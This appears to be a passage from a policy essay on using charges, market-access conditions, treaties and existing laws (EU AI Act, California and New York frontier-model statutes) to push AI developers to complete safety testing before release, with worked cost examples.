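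*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds off using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A charge that slows only the leader's companies makes catching up easier, so it could bring forward the dangerous deployment it was meant to prevent.

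Governments often cite foreign competition as a reason not to regulate at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replies that China has regulated AI since 2021 and still become a strong competitor. This is evidence against the claim that any regulation ruins a country's ability to compete. But China's most important rule, on generative AI, was mainly meant to control models' output, and complying with it may delay a release much less than months of safety testing would.

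**Conditional market access.** A country can require foreign developers to test for 5.5 months before selling to its residents. Suppose 30% of B's sales are in that country. B could wait only there and release everywhere else after 1.8 months, which would cost it $45m, compared with $81m if it waited everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the same problem with documentation, where a provider can give European customers full documentation and others the bare minimum because it has already done the expensive part, building the model.

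Releasing a model later in the country than abroad does little for safety if the model can attack computers across borders. The country should therefore admit only models that completed the tests before their first release anywhere. B would accept this rule if it earned more than $81m per model from selling in the country. If a model earned $1bn in profit worldwide and 30% of that came from the country, B would lose $300m by leaving, so it would comply. If only 2% came from the country, B would lose $20m and would leave. Ten countries of that size acting together could withhold $200m, which would be enough to make B comply.

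**Border charges.** The country could charge B instead of banning the model. The charge would equal what a domestic developer pays, minus whatever B has already paid at home. This treats domestic and foreign developers alike, but other governments may see it as a tariff. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, most of which American companies provided. They suggest that countries act in a coalition, which would be harder to intimidate.

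Neither approach works well against models that people can download for free. The country has no sale to tax or ban, and users can run the models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosted models as an unsolved problem for token taxes and propose an international register of advanced chips. Restricting paid services may also push customers towards free models. After a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Lawfare warned that foreign businesses would look for alternatives, and that the most readily available were Chinese and open-source.

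**Reciprocal rules.** Countries could agree to require the same tests and accept one another's results, so that no developer gains by moving. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds some common ground. A framework from the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release, the Emirati company G42 increases scrutiny as its models become more capable, and the EU has special duties for the most capable models. But the first two are developers' own frameworks, which they can change more easily than a country can change a treaty.

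A treaty would also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions long negotiations, less national control and fewer chances to experiment with different rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, point out that countries and companies can act strategically to protect their interests in the international competition over how to regulate AI. A narrow agreement on a few tests would give them less to fight over than a complete common code. *Beyond Training* sensibly suggests that an international body is better placed to verify what developers do, and national authorities to enforce the rules.

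Government projects are the hardest case. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) acknowledges that national AI programmes could bypass a voluntary regulator, and that governments could press or pay private developers to ignore it. A market ban does little to stop a state from building a model for its own use.

### The law in late 2026

The EU comes closest to requiring testing by law. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find, but the Act doesn't specify how long testing must last. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

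Such a fine punishes a breach rather than pricing risk, so a developer that follows the rules and still causes an accident owes nothing under Article 101. The maximum fine could still deter breaches effectively. For a developer with sales of $2bn a month, it would be $720m, enough to outweigh the $81m gain from skipping tests if the chance of paying it were above about 11%. Actual fines may be much smaller.

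US states also regulate the most capable models, while the federal government focuses on promoting innovation. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) reports that California and New York both have laws requiring binding safety frameworks, which set out how developers will assess and manage serious risks. Neither state charges developers for risk, and how long they test depends largely on what they write in their frameworks.

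California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, caps penalties at $1m per violation. If a developer promised 5.5 months of testing in its framework but secretly stopped at 1.8, a single maximum penalty would recover only a small part of its $81m gain, even if it was certain to be caught. The law may still work through publicity, since customers and investors can compare what a developer promised with what it did. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House Accord provides for outside audits but is voluntary.

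Governments have started to tax AI for reasons other than safety testing. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A developer would owe the same tax on electricity used for testing as on electricity used for training. Faivre and Cen also list other recent US tax proposals, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax on large AI companies' shares, but none of these taxes would depend on how well a developer tests its models.

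A federal charge for under-testing might be easier to pass than a federal testing requirement. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 of 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. But the procedure covers only measures that change taxes or spending, so Congress might have to pass the audit rules separately.
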